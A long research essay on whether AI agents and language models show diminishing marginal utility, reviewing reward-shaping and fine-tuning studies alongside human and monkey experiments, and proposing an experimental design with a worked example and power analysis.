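Rewording also cannot rule out derived diminishing value, because the payoffs that cause it stay the same. Mikaelson and colleagues found an example when they reworded scenarios in which models chose cautiously. In three of them, a low outcome meant less of something, such as revenue, and the certainty equivalent moved by 15% to 24% of the range of payoffs. In three matched scenarios, a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and the certainty equivalent moved by only 1% to 6%. The models had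 been equally far from maximising expected value in both groups. The models' most stable caution thus came from a threshold in the task, and an experimenter would have to remove that threshold to find out whether any caution would remain.

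## Experiments that change the reward or the training

Researchers who train their own agents can change what an agent learns to pursue, whereas rewording an offer leaves the agent unchanged. Several teams have deliberately reduced the reward for a good as the agent gets more of it, and others have unintentionally distorted the value of points while trying to keep training stable.

### Rewards that shrink by design

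*Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to stop the faster agent in a shared game from taking nearly everything. Two agents collect apples on a five-by-five grid, and one can move twice as fast as the other. Each apple earns one point, but during training the researchers multiplied that point by a factor that fell as the agent earned more points over the last five time steps. One version of the factor was e^(−I/τ), where I is the number of points earned in that period and τ sets how fast the reward shrinks. If τ is 2, the next apple is worth 1 point to an agent with no recent apples, 0.61 after one and 0.37 after two.

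The slower agent collected more apples under this kind of rule, but only when apples were plentiful. When they grew back at a quarter of the usual rate, the faster agent still dominated, presumably because it rarely collected enough apples in a short time for the factor to matter. Sun and colleagues modelled the rule on the law of diminishing marginal utility, but it produces satiation. After five time steps without an apple, the next one is worth a full point again, even to an agent that has collected hundreds.

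Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, studied rewards that shrink with each visit to a place and do not recover until the episode ends. The first visit gives a reward of r, the second λr and the third λ²r, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. If the first reward is 10 and λ is 0.5, the rewards are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total within an episode never exceeds 20.

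The Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning relies, doesn't hold for rewards that shrink with each visit. In that equation, the value of being somewhere is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. Suppose an agent stays forever in a place where the reward starts at 10 and halves with each visit, and it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Its rewards are worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18.2. The Bellman equation gives 10 + 0.9 × 18.2, or about 26.4, because the 18.2 it adds for the next step is the value of a first visit. The size of the error depends on how often the agent will return. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore have the agent also learn how many future visits it expects to make to each place, with later visits counting for less. Here that number is 1.82, and subtracting 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 × 1.82 from 26.4 gives 18.2.

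Agents did best when they used the true λ. In a maze of four rooms with a true λ of 0.5, agents that assumed no decline stayed too long at each reward, and agents that assumed each reward would vanish after one visit left too early. A researcher who inferred values from how long the first group stayed would conclude that the rewards hardly lost value for those agents, but they stayed because they wrongly expected no decline.

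The formula also covers two different causes of diminishing value. Moskovitz and colleagues introduce it with two examples. A second ice cream cone tastes less good than the first, which is satiation. Brambles yield less fruit for the same work once the easiest fruit is gone, which is derived diminishing value. An agent trained on the formula would behave identically in both cases.

*Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, by Malerba and Mannion, is the closest match to Marshall's version of the law because its reward depends on how much the agent has collected in total. The agent gathers coloured items, and in one family of utility functions each item adds a fixed amount up to a threshold and nothing after that. If red items have a value of 10 and a threshold of two, the first two add 10 each and the third adds nothing. The agent needs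 to observe its running total because the right action can depend on what it already has, even when the grid looks the same. It also receives a description of the utility function, so one network can learn to pursue different thresholds in different episodes.

The AI Economist is a simulated economy that Salesforce researchers introduced in 2020 to study taxation. Its workers gather materials, trade and build houses to earn coins. A worker's utility is a concave function of its coins minus a penalty that rises linearly with its labour, so a well-trained worker should be willing to do less work for each additional coin as it gets richer.

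A researcher measuring how much effort an agent will make for a reward would look for that pattern, but here the designers wrote it into the objective. Whether a trained worker shows the pattern depends on whether training succeeded, so the result can't confirm the law or count against it. Such agents are more useful for checking a test, because a method that can't detect the pattern in an agent trained to show it is unlikely to detect it in any other agent.

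### Market prices that emerge from learning

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind study by Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), agents learned from scratch to produce, swap and eat apples and bananas. There was no money, and each of the 16 agents in a population learned only from its own experience. The researchers changed the supply of a fruit, or the demand for it, and trained a new population. Production, consumption and prices largely moved in the directions that textbook economics predicts. Prices also differed between parts of the map, and some agents learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and carry it to where it was expensive.

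Agents earn reward for eating fruit and avoiding hunger, but not for holding fruit. Johanson and colleagues contrast this with earlier simulations that reward agents for carrying coins or use a Cobb–Douglas reward function, such as √(xy), under which each good's marginal value falls as its quantity rises. Hunger could still make fruit less valuable for a while after a meal, which would again be satiation, here caused by the payoffs. A hungry agent that eats a fruit earns the reward for it and ends the hunger penalty, while a second fruit straight afterwards brings only the reward.

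Realistic prices can emerge even when no agent has diminishing utility. Suppose three agents can each eat ten apples before the episode ends. The first values each of its apples at 3 bananas, the second at 2 and the third at 1. At a price of 2.5 bananas per apple, the group wants ten apples. At 1.5 it wants twenty, and at 0.5 it wants thirty. The market demand curve slopes downward because the agents have different tastes and limited time.

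To learn about an individual agent's marginal utility, a researcher would need to record what it offers for another apple when it holds different numbers of apples. That may be difficult in this setting because, as Johanson and colleagues note, once agents learn that eating fruit earns a reward, they eat it whenever they can and have none left to experiment with trading. If an agent's stock stays near zero, its choices are little evidence of how it would value another apple if it had forty.

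### Clipped rewards and compressed returns

Engineers sometimes change the value of points for technical reasons. Scores vary widely between video games, which makes it hard to train agents on all of them with the same settings. DeepMind addressed this by clipping rewards when it trained its deep Q-network on dozens of Atari games in 2015. Any reward above 1 became 1, and any below −1 became −1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet scores 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping, each gives the agent a reward of 1.

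This agent values 200 points received at once no more than 10, so its utility seems to diminish sharply when measured in game points. But it values twenty 10-point pellets twenty times as much as one, and its thousandth pellet as much as its first. An agent with a concave utility function over its total score would value 200 points the same however they arrived. Splitting a large award of points into smaller ones, without changing the timing or risk, would therefore distinguish the two kinds of agent.

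Another technique compresses the return, which is the total reward the agent can expect from now on. In 2018 a team at DeepMind trained Atari agents on a function close to the square root of the return, which kept the numbers manageable without making all gains equal. When outcomes are certain, this leaves the best choice unchanged, because a larger return also has a larger square root. For example, the square root of 49 is 7, and the square root of 36 is 6.

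Random outcomes can reverse the choice, because the network learns the average of the compressed returns:

| Option | Average return | Average square root of the return |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 36 points | 36 | 6 |
| An even chance of 100 points or nothing | 50 | 5 |

An agent trained on ordinary returns takes the gamble, and one trained on their square roots takes the sure 36. The second choice depends on taking the square roots before averaging. If the engineers averaged first and then took the square root, the gamble would score √50, or about 7.1, and the agent would take the gamble. Malerba and Mannion draw the same distinction more generally, between the average utility of the returns and the utility of the average return. The two are equal when the utility function is linear.

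The agent trained on square roots is as risk-averse as an agent with U = √x, even though nobody set out to make it cautious. Its caution does not depend on the points it has already scored, because a return includes only future rewards. It makes the same choice with 0 points or 10,000, as long as its score has no effect on what can happen next. Its choice does depend on what it expects to earn later. If another 300 points are certain to follow either option, the sure amount has a value of √336, or about 18.3, and the gamble has an average value of ½(√400 + √300), or about 18.7, so the agent now takes the gamble. A researcher who varied only the current score would find no effect of wealth and would miss that the agent takes more risks when its future income is higher.

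### Before and after instruction tuning

Comparing versions of a language model from different stages of training could show whether a particular stage introduces a utility function for money. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* did this with six open models of seven or eight billion parameters. Each model chose between pairs of lotteries with average payoffs of $100 to $1,000. The table shows how often the best-fitting utility function predicted choices that were not used to fit it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

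| Model | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained only | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pretrained only | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Specialised in mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Trained on reasoning | 60% |

The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models behave more like agents with a standard utility function than either pretrained models or models aligned through reinforcement learning from human feedback. But they do not identify which of the six models, if any, were aligned this way, and the group seems to consist of the mathematics and reasoning models. The study therefore provides little evidence about the further alignment that commercial assistants receive.

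The comparison between pretrained and instruction-tuned models measures how regular the choices were, not how curved the utility function was. The models also received different prompts, because a pretrained model does not naturally answer questions. Some of the pretrained models' irregular choices may therefore be failures to follow the prompt format.

The estimates of curvature are harder to use. Qwen's coefficient of relative risk aversion was 0.66 before instruction tuning and 0.56 after it, but the range of plausible values before tuning (0.28 to 1.19) contains the range after it. There may also be an error in the data, because six of the seven accuracy figures reported for the main set of lotteries are identical for the two Qwen models to two decimal places, which is unlikely to be chance.

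Llama's coefficient rose from about 0.9 to 3.5, which would mean a large increase in risk aversion. Those figures come from Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to the timing of consumption. This formula predicted 94% of the instruction-tuned model's choices, while constant relative risk aversion predicted 56%. Yet with the same coefficient, both formulas rank single lotteries by the same certainty equivalent, apart from small constants that keep the computation stable.

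The gap must therefore come mainly from how the researchers scaled utility and noise. Under the standard formula for constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient of 3.5, going from $100 to $1,000 adds only about 0.000004 units of utility. Under the researchers' starting assumptions, the noise was likely to be large enough to hide such a difference. I would want to see the increase in Llama's coefficient confirmed with a fit that avoids this problem.

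The paper's estimates do not support its further claim that the best-fitting utility functions were often non-concave, which would contradict the law of diminishing marginal utility. The average coefficients for all six best-fitting functions imply risk aversion, but this result was almost inevitable because the researchers' starting assumptions allowed only positive coefficients.

### Training a model to a chosen curve

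The same researchers also trained the models to follow particular utility functions. They used each target function to choose between lotteries, then trained the models on those choices. Their more successful method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. On new lotteries, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched 92% of the target's choices after training on logarithmic utility, and 98% after training on a coefficient of −5, which describes an agent whose next dollar becomes 32 times as valuable when its wealth doubles. The target functions themselves would have scored about 94% and nearly 100%, because the researchers had added noise to the choices. Training produced steeply rising marginal utility about as easily as diminishing marginal utility.

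The effects carried over to some other tasks. When the trained Llama model chose among four lotteries, it still matched 78% to 83% of the choices for these two targets, where guessing would score 25%. On a 13-question test of investors' risk tolerance, training on the coefficient of −5 raised the model's score from 25.6 to 28.9, and training on logarithmic utility lowered it to 24.9. In a separate test, the researchers asked versions of Qwen2.5 7B how likely they were to take various risks. Training changed the answers about money most and affected those about health, recreation, ethics and social life much less.

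Buchanan and Foster controlled the shape of the curve more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of portfolios, valuing each one with the same quadratic formula as in their main study. For each pair, they calculated the log odds that an agent with the target β should give to the first option:

target log odds = κ(V_A − V_B),

where V_A and V_B are the values of the two portfolios and κ sets how strongly the choice responds to value. Training then reduced the difference between these log odds and the gap between the model's logits for "A" and "B". One target, a β of 0.0001, is close to risk neutrality. The other, 0.0045, makes the marginal utility of return fall by about 16% between a return of zero and a return of 18%.

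On portfolio pairs that the models had not seen in training, Buchanan and Foster estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are about 4.3 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors away from the targets. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though they are too small to matter for most choices.

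Training also made the choices much more consistent. The last column below applies the fitted formula to a choice between a portfolio with a 12% expected return and a 35% standard deviation and a safer one with 6% and 10%:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Estimated β | Estimated κ | Predicted chance of choosing the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 45% |
| Target of 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.72 | 57% |
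| Target of 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.00 | 99.7% |

The untuned model has by far the highest risk aversion, but its low κ keeps its choice close to 50/50. Comparing acceptance rates alone would miss most of the change in β between the first two rows.

Training a model to have the right coefficient does not guarantee a stable preference. An earlier attempt produced models with almost exactly the intended values of β, but adding a clearly inferior third portfolio considerably changed their odds between the original two. On the scale where 1 means no change, the model with the lower target scored 0.36 and the one with the higher target scored 0.59, compared with 0.92 for the untuned model. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for this and other inconsistencies, which raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.80. The model with the higher target also became slightly less consistent in another way, with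 circular preferences in 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios.

The results may also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios to the untuned model in a more compact format, its estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, almost as low as the fine-tuned model's. They do not report testing the fine-tuned models with other wordings, so it is unclear whether training gave the models an attitude to risk or a way of answering one particular prompt.

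### Whether installed curvature is a preference

One could argue that curvature installed by training is always an artefact. Buchanan and Foster chose the value of β and could have chosen another. The model learned to turn four numbers into a letter, and its accuracy doesn't show that it values additional returns less. On this view, diminishing utility would be a finding about the agent only if it appeared without anyone training for it or spread well beyond the training task.

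The opposing argument is that every preference has a cause. Marshall's tea drinker did not choose his tastes either, and we don't call them artefacts just because his upbringing produced them. If a utility function is just a way to represent an agent's choices, it only has to fit those choices, however the agent came to make them. Buchanan and Foster take this side when they write that a principal can "install its preferred risk attitude" in a model.

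I find the second argument more convincing. If preferences didn't count when training deliberately produced them, a reinforcement-learning agent could not have any preferences at all, including a linear one for points. But the argument only works if the agent's choices reflect a stable valuation. Clipped rewards don't meet this condition for game points, because how much the agent values 200 points depends on how the game divides them up. Compressed returns can produce stable risk aversion, but they can't make additional points worth less to the agent as its past earnings accumulate.

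For someone who accepts the second argument, the important tests are whether the fine-tuned model shows the same β when the experimenter rewords the prompt, reverses the options or lets it reason before answering. The model doesn't have to show the same caution about health or job offers, since people's attitudes to risk also differ between areas of life. The small effect of lottery training on questions outside finance would therefore not count against the argument.

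Transfer tests matter more to someone who suspects that the result is an artefact of the percentage format. One test would describe the same kind of risk in dollars. Suppose the model manages $10,000 and can choose between a sure gain and an even chance of gaining $4,000 or nothing. The gamble is worth about $1,783 with a β of 0.0045, and about $1,996 with a β of 0.0001. If the two fine-tuned models switched to the sure gain near those amounts, they would have learned more than a response to percentages. A further test would train both models on unrelated material and repeat the question to see whether the difference of about $213 remained.

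## An experiment that could separate the explanations

In the language-model experiments so far, an agent's holdings either resulted from its own earlier choices or did not vary at all. Neither design is a good test of how holdings affect choices. Economists testing the law on people solved this problem by handing out the goods themselves.

### People with one mug or four

Horowitz, List and McConnell (2007), in *A Test of Diminishing Marginal Value*, set out to test the law of diminishing marginal value directly because economists had accepted it mainly on intuition. Nearly 900 people took part. In the first experiments, held near Washington DC in the mid-1990s, each person received some mugs or flashlights and wrote down the least money they would accept to give some back. The experimenters then drew a buying price at random. Anyone who had asked for that amount or less sold at the drawn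 price, and everyone else kept their goods. Under this procedure, asking for more than your true minimum cannot raise the price you receive, but it can lose you a sale you wanted.

People with one mug asked for $5.03 on average to give it up. People with three asked for $4.40 to give up one, and people with four asked for $3.60. Only the difference between one and four mugs was statistically significant, but all eleven comparisons between treatments went in the direction the law predicts.

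However, the experimenters gave the same endowment to everyone in a group. The people with four mugs were all swim-club parents or members of one parent–teacher association, while over half of those who priced one mug out of three were undergraduates. The answers about giving up two or three mugs suggest that this may have mattered, because we can subtract them to get an average price for each step:

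| Mug given up | People who started with four | People who started with three |
|---|---|---|
| From four mugs to three | $3.60 | |
| From three to two | $3.17 | $4.40 |
| From two to one | $3.32 | $4.27 |
| From one to none | | $5.03 |

One group asked for $3.17 to go from three mugs to two, and the other asked for $4.40. Within each group, the asking price hardly rose as people had fewer mugs left. Some of the difference between people with three mugs and people with four may therefore come from who they were or what they started with, rather than how many mugs they had left.

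The second test has a cleaner design. At a sports-card show in 2001, visitors who filled in a survey received one or three ticket stubs from a famous baseball game, and could then swap one for a stub from a famous football game. What they received changed every hour, so it depended only on when they came to the table. Of those with one stub, 22.5% swapped, compared with 77.5% of those with three. Among visitors who started with football stubs instead, the figures were 27.5% and 87.5%. When visitors had to give up two stubs instead of one, fewer than half of those with three agreed to swap.

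The swaps also show why an experimenter should not confuse owning a good with having a lot of it. If 22.5% of people prefer the football stub and the rest prefer the baseball stub, about 77.5% of those given one football stub should have swapped it, but only 27.5% did. Many people evidently preferred whichever stub they already had. Comparing a buyer who has none with a seller who has one would mix this attachment with the effect of holdings. Language models may show the opposite bias, since *Sparks of Rationality* reports that every model tested set lower selling prices than buying prices for ordinary consumer goods. A test can avoid the problem by giving the agent at least one unit in every condition and only offering it more.

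The experimenter also has to change the supply of only one good, rather than make the agent generally rich or poor. Horowitz and colleagues note that experiments in which animals go without food come close to testing the law but fail to, because they make every consumption good scarce at once.

### Monkeys that have had enough juice

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his group at Cambridge have measured how the value of a drink falls as a monkey consumes it. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, analysed 74,659 choices by two rhesus monkeys between bundles of two liquids. In a typical test, one option was 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice, and the other was 0.3 ml of grape juice plus a varying amount of blackcurrant. At first the monkey chose the two options equally often when the second included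 0.1 ml of blackcurrant, so the 0.3 ml of grape juice was worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant to it. As the session went on, the monkey needed more and more blackcurrant in the second option to choose it half the time, because grape juice had lost value relative to blackcurrant.

The monkeys had no stock of juice, so this is satiation rather than an effect of holdings, but the method is useful for studying both. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues compared the amounts at which the monkey was indifferent, because at other points on the curve a change in how consistently it chose could be mistaken for a change in value. They also confirmed that the trial's position within a block did not explain the choices. If both juices had lost value at the same rate, the indifference point would not have moved, and their measure would have missed the change. Any measure based on exchanging one good for another has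 this limitation.

In a later experiment, reported in *Worth the work?*, Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023) built a joystick with adjustable resistance and gave two monkeys choices between options that differed in the amount of juice, the effort required, or both. They divided each session into quarters and found that the utility of juice fell as the monkeys drank. In one example, a monkey that had strongly preferred 0.25 ml to 0.2 ml for the same effort chose the smaller amount more often later in the session.

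Burrell and colleagues also expected the monkeys to tire and become more sensitive to effort, but both became less sensitive. They explain this as adaptation, in which each monkey judged effort against what it had recently experienced, and they found that choices depended on the effort made over at least the previous 27 trials. However, the monkeys also responded less to juice, and both responses would weaken if the monkeys were simply choosing more carelessly. The ratio of the two responses in each quarter would help to tell these explanations apart, because carelessness weakens both by the same proportion.

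Gambles are another possible measure, but a shortage of one good can change how someone gambles with another. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, found that people on average took more risks with money as they got hungry. A sensible precaution, from *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, is to measure the same animal's utility on the same day with both gambles and sure amounts.

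### A design for artificial agents

Suppose that an agent holds some units of a good and some points, and somebody offers it one more unit at a stated price. It accepts or declines. The experimenter states how many points each unit will score, that there is room for any number of units, that delivery is certain and that no better offer will follow. These statements remove the obvious sources of derived diminishing value. For each prompt, a computer then draws a value for everything in this table, independently of the rest:

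| What varies | Values | Reason for varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Units held | 1, 10, 20, 30 or 40 | To measure the effect of holdings |
| Points held | 100, 200 or 400 | To separate wealth in points from stock of the good |
| Price | 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 points | To separate a lower value from noisier choices |
| Score for the next unit, with n units held | 6, 8 − 0.1n or 4 + 0.1n | To see whether choices follow the payoffs |
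| Name of the good | Apples, or an invented name such as "dorvels" | To make recall of the law less likely |
| Goal | Maximise points, balance two aims, or none stated | To see whether the fall depends on an instruction |
| Question | "Do you accept?" or "Do you decline?" | To detect a habit of saying yes |
| Round and partner | Any of ten rounds and several partners | To detect drift and differences in trust |

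Crossing all these factors would produce thousands of combinations, but the experimenter doesn't need many answers for each one. Drawing combinations at random makes the factors roughly independent, so a regression can use every answer to estimate every effect.

In the barter game, an agent with a large stock was often late in the game and had dealt with its partners before. Here an agent with forty units is no more likely than one with ten to be in round nine, or to face a partner who has cheated. To preserve this over ten rounds, the experimenter can redraw the holdings each time and announce that one round, chosen at random, will count. Wang, Yao and colleagues use the same payment rule, which gives the agent no reason to treat earlier rounds as savings. They also found that asking for 25 decisions in one prompt made small models much less coherent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the consistency score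 in a task about risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739. It is therefore better to ask for one decision at a time, and to put some offers in separate conversations so that the agent cannot copy its earlier answers.

The descriptions of apples and dorvels should match in length as well as in stated use. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View*, Llama 3.3 70B would pay about HK$1,874 extra for a hotel room with club access. When the researchers deleted a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails, the figure dropped to HK$864. A longer description of either good could have an effect this large, which a reader might attribute to familiarity.

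For models with public weights, the experimenter can give the same prompts to the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned version and the final assistant. Diminishing marginal utility probably comes from human text if the pretrained model already shows it, and from post-training if only the later versions do. A model fine-tuned to follow a known utility curve can serve as a control.

With reinforcement-learning agents, the three scoring rules become reward functions, and the experimenter trains a separate set of agents on each. Training has to cover the whole range of holdings. Otherwise an agent may respond oddly to forty units just because it has never held that many.

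### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how the agent's reservation price should change as it holds more units, with everything else the same. It includes a version that measures that price in minutes of a user's waiting time, because prices in points cannot be used to tell whether the agent's utility for points is curved.

| Explanation | Every unit scores 6 | Later units score less | Later units score more | Every unit scores 6, price in minutes | Further sign |
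|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pursuit of points | No change | Falls with the score | Rises with the score | No change | Same for apples and dorvels |
| Intrinsic diminishing utility for the good | Falls | Falls faster than the score | Rises more slowly than the score, or falls | Falls | Depends on units held |
| Intrinsic diminishing utility for points | No change | Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Falls | Depends on points held, whatever their source |
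| Recall of the textbook law | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Weaker for dorvels |
| Agreement | No change, but too high | Falls with the score | Rises with the score | No change, but too high | Reverses when the question is about declining |
| Fatigue over rounds | No change within a round | Falls with the score | Rises with the score | No change within a round | Falls from one round to the next |

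A long conversation can change a language model's answers much as fatigue would, for instance because the model starts to repeat itself or loses track of its instructions. "Fatigue" is a loose term for this, since a language model does not tire.

The rule that makes later units score more is the most useful of the three, and the one that makes them score less is the least useful because almost every explanation then predicts a falling reservation price. Suppose an agent follows the score but also values each further unit 0.02 points less than the one before. Its reservation price will change by −0.02 points per unit held when every unit scores the same, by −0.12 when each unit scores 0.1 less than the one before, and by +0.08 when each scores 0.1 more. A model that ignores the scores and merely repeats the law of diminishing marginal utility might produce −0.02 under all three rules.

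A model could also work out the score correctly and then lower it slightly because it recalls the law of diminishing marginal utility, which would give the same three numbers as intrinsic diminishing utility for the good. The invented name is meant to separate these two explanations, but it may not be enough. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, includes a test of whether models recognise the role of diminishing marginal utility in consumption decisions. A model that can do this for one good can probably do it for dorvels. If the fall is equally large for both names, recall is less likely but still possible.

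### An error or a preference

The hardest choice is what to tell the agent about its goal. Suppose the experimenter tells a model to maximise its points, and every unit is worth 6 points. If the model gives up 5 points for its second unit but refuses to do so for its forty-first, it misses a net gain of one point. The refusal shows that the model failed to follow the instruction, but it shows little about what the model values.

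If the experimenter mentions no goal, no answer is a mistake, but the model has to supply its own goal. It would most likely draw that goal from human text, in which someone with forty apples rarely wants another. The fall in its reservation price could then reflect how a typical shopper values apples rather than the model's own preferences.

Experimental economists usually avoid this difficulty through induced value. They pay people real money for tokens according to a fixed schedule, so they know what each token is worth to the person holding it. But a payment to a language model is only text in its prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that models "may lack an intrinsic utility function", and found that hypothetical payments did not substantially affect how coherent the models' choices were.

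Buchanan and Foster defend the open prompt on practical grounds. Someone who delegates decisions to a model cannot specify every trade-off in advance, so it matters what the model does by default. This is a good reason to run the version with no goal. If a purchasing assistant stops at forty units because most people would, its owner bears the consequences wherever the habit came from. The habit could also be a preference even if it came from human text, just as it could if it came from fine-tuning. If the fall depended on the imagined shopper, it would be an artefact, and it should shrink or vanish when the good is unfamiliar or the prompt describes a warehouse instead of a household.

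The version with a stated goal is still useful as a check on competence. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check in tests that let the model decide how to balance two goals, such as efficiency and equality when assigning tasks to workers. Besides measuring how a model makes the trade-off, it reports how consistent the model's choices are and how well the model performs with a single, clearly specified objective in the same or a very similar setting. If a model cannot pursue one goal competently, its way of balancing two is hard to interpret.

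Their approach also suggests an option between giving the model a fixed goal and giving it none. The experimenter can tell the model to earn points and to keep a user's waiting time short, without saying how many minutes a point is worth. A model that will spend ten minutes on another unit when it has 100 points, but only three when it has 400, is still following these instructions. The model also has less to infer than it would with no goal, because the instructions name the two things that matter. It still has to infer the exchange rate, and may assume that a user with plenty of points is in no hurry to earn more.

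Each version of the goal therefore leaves some doubt, but combining them can reduce it. Suppose a model maximises points almost perfectly when told to, and correctly states how many points each purchase would add. If it will nevertheless spend fewer minutes for the same number of extra points as its total grows, poor arithmetic is not the reason. If the decline is also about the same size for apples and dorvels, and across many wordings, it would be reasonable to call it intrinsic diminishing utility for points.

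If the fall appears only when the model is told to maximise points, the experimenter could ask it in a separate conversation how much another unit would add to the score. A wrong answer would suggest a miscalculation. If the model answers correctly but still refuses the unit, something other than the score is affecting its choice, perhaps a habit from training that the instruction did not override.

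### A worked analysis with invented data

The following acceptance rates are invented. They describe an imaginary model that receives 6 points for every unit:

| Price in points | Acceptance with 10 units held | Acceptance with 30 units held |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 69% |
| 6 | 50% | 45% |
| 8 | 27% | 23% |

The noisy acceptance rule suggests fitting a logit model, in which

log odds of acceptance = a + b × (units held) + c × (price).

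The invented rates fit a = 3.1, b = −0.01 and c = −0.5. For example, with 10 units held and a price of 6, the log odds are 3.1 − 0.1 − 3 = 0, which corresponds to a rate of 50%. With 30 units held at the same price, the log odds are −0.2, which corresponds to 45%.

Dividing b by c, much as Kireyev divided the weights for hotels, gives 0.02. Each additional unit held therefore lowers the reservation price by 0.02 points, so the price falls from 6 points with 10 units to 5.6 with 30.

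The simple formula assumes that holdings do not affect how consistently the model chooses. The analyst can check this by adding a term for units held multiplied by price. In the invented data, the coefficient on this term is zero, because the log odds drop by 2 between a price of 4 and a price of 8 at both levels of holdings. If the model chose more randomly when it held 30 units, the drop would be smaller at that level.

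A ratio also needs its own margin of error. The usual approximation, called the delta method, combines the variances of the two coefficients:

variance of b/c ≈ (b/c)² × [var(b)/b² + var(c)/c² − 2cov(b, c)/(bc)].

With 1,840 independent choices at each level of holdings, spread evenly over the three prices, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 0.006 to 0.034 points per unit. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from b.

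The method fails when an agent barely responds to price, because the method then divides by a number close to zero. Some of the small models that *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View* tested even had a positive coefficient on price, as if they preferred paying more. The method also fails when an agent makes no errors. When told that the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the cheaper room every time, and no finite coefficients could fit its choices. An agent that maximised points without error would cause the same problem here, because it would accept every price below 6 and refuse every price above it. The experimenter should then use smaller price steps, such as 5.8, 5.9 and 6.1, to find where the agent switches at each level of holdings.

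### How many choices, and how many wordings

The change from 50% to 45% in the table is small, and detecting it takes a lot of data. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent choices needed in each condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560.

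1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. At a single price, each condition needs about 1,560 choices, so two conditions need about 3,120. Spreading the choices over the three prices raises the number per condition to about 1,840, because answers near 50% are the most informative about a shift and some prices give answers further from 50%.

Comparing more extreme holdings increases statistical power without requiring more choices. If the holdings were 1 and 40 units instead of 10 and 30, the same imaginary model would accept about 52% of offers at a price of 6 when holding 1 unit and 43% when holding 40, and about 410 choices per condition would be enough. The ticket-stub experiment could use 40 people per condition only because its effect was so large, at 55 percentage points or more.

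Independence between observations matters more for language models than for people. At a temperature of zero, asking the same question 1,560 times should produce the same answer every time, so the repeats count as only one observation. At a higher temperature, the repeats will measure the acceptance rate for that prompt precisely, but they can't show whether another wording would have given a different rate.

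Suppose the acceptance rate averages 50% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Twenty wordings with 78 answers each give 1,560 answers, but they estimate the average only as precisely as about 380 independent choices would. With one wording, the standard error would never fall below 10 points, however many answers the experimenter collected. The mug experiment had a similar weakness, because the 67 people with four mugs came from only two groups.

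Using every wording at both levels of holdings removes much of this problem, because if a wording makes the model more likely to accept in general, it raises both rates and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between them. The effect of holdings can still vary from one wording to another. If the drop in acceptance averages 5 points but has a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings, the experimenter needs at least 32 wordings for 80% power, even with unlimited answers to each one.

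A small pilot can show how much the results vary between wordings. Fish and colleagues tried 36 versions of the prompt for their test of patience and found little effect on the result, so some tasks may need fewer wordings. For open-weight models that answer with a single token, the experimenter can calculate the acceptance rate for a prompt from the logits, without repeated sampling, and use the whole budget for new wordings, goods and levels of holdings.
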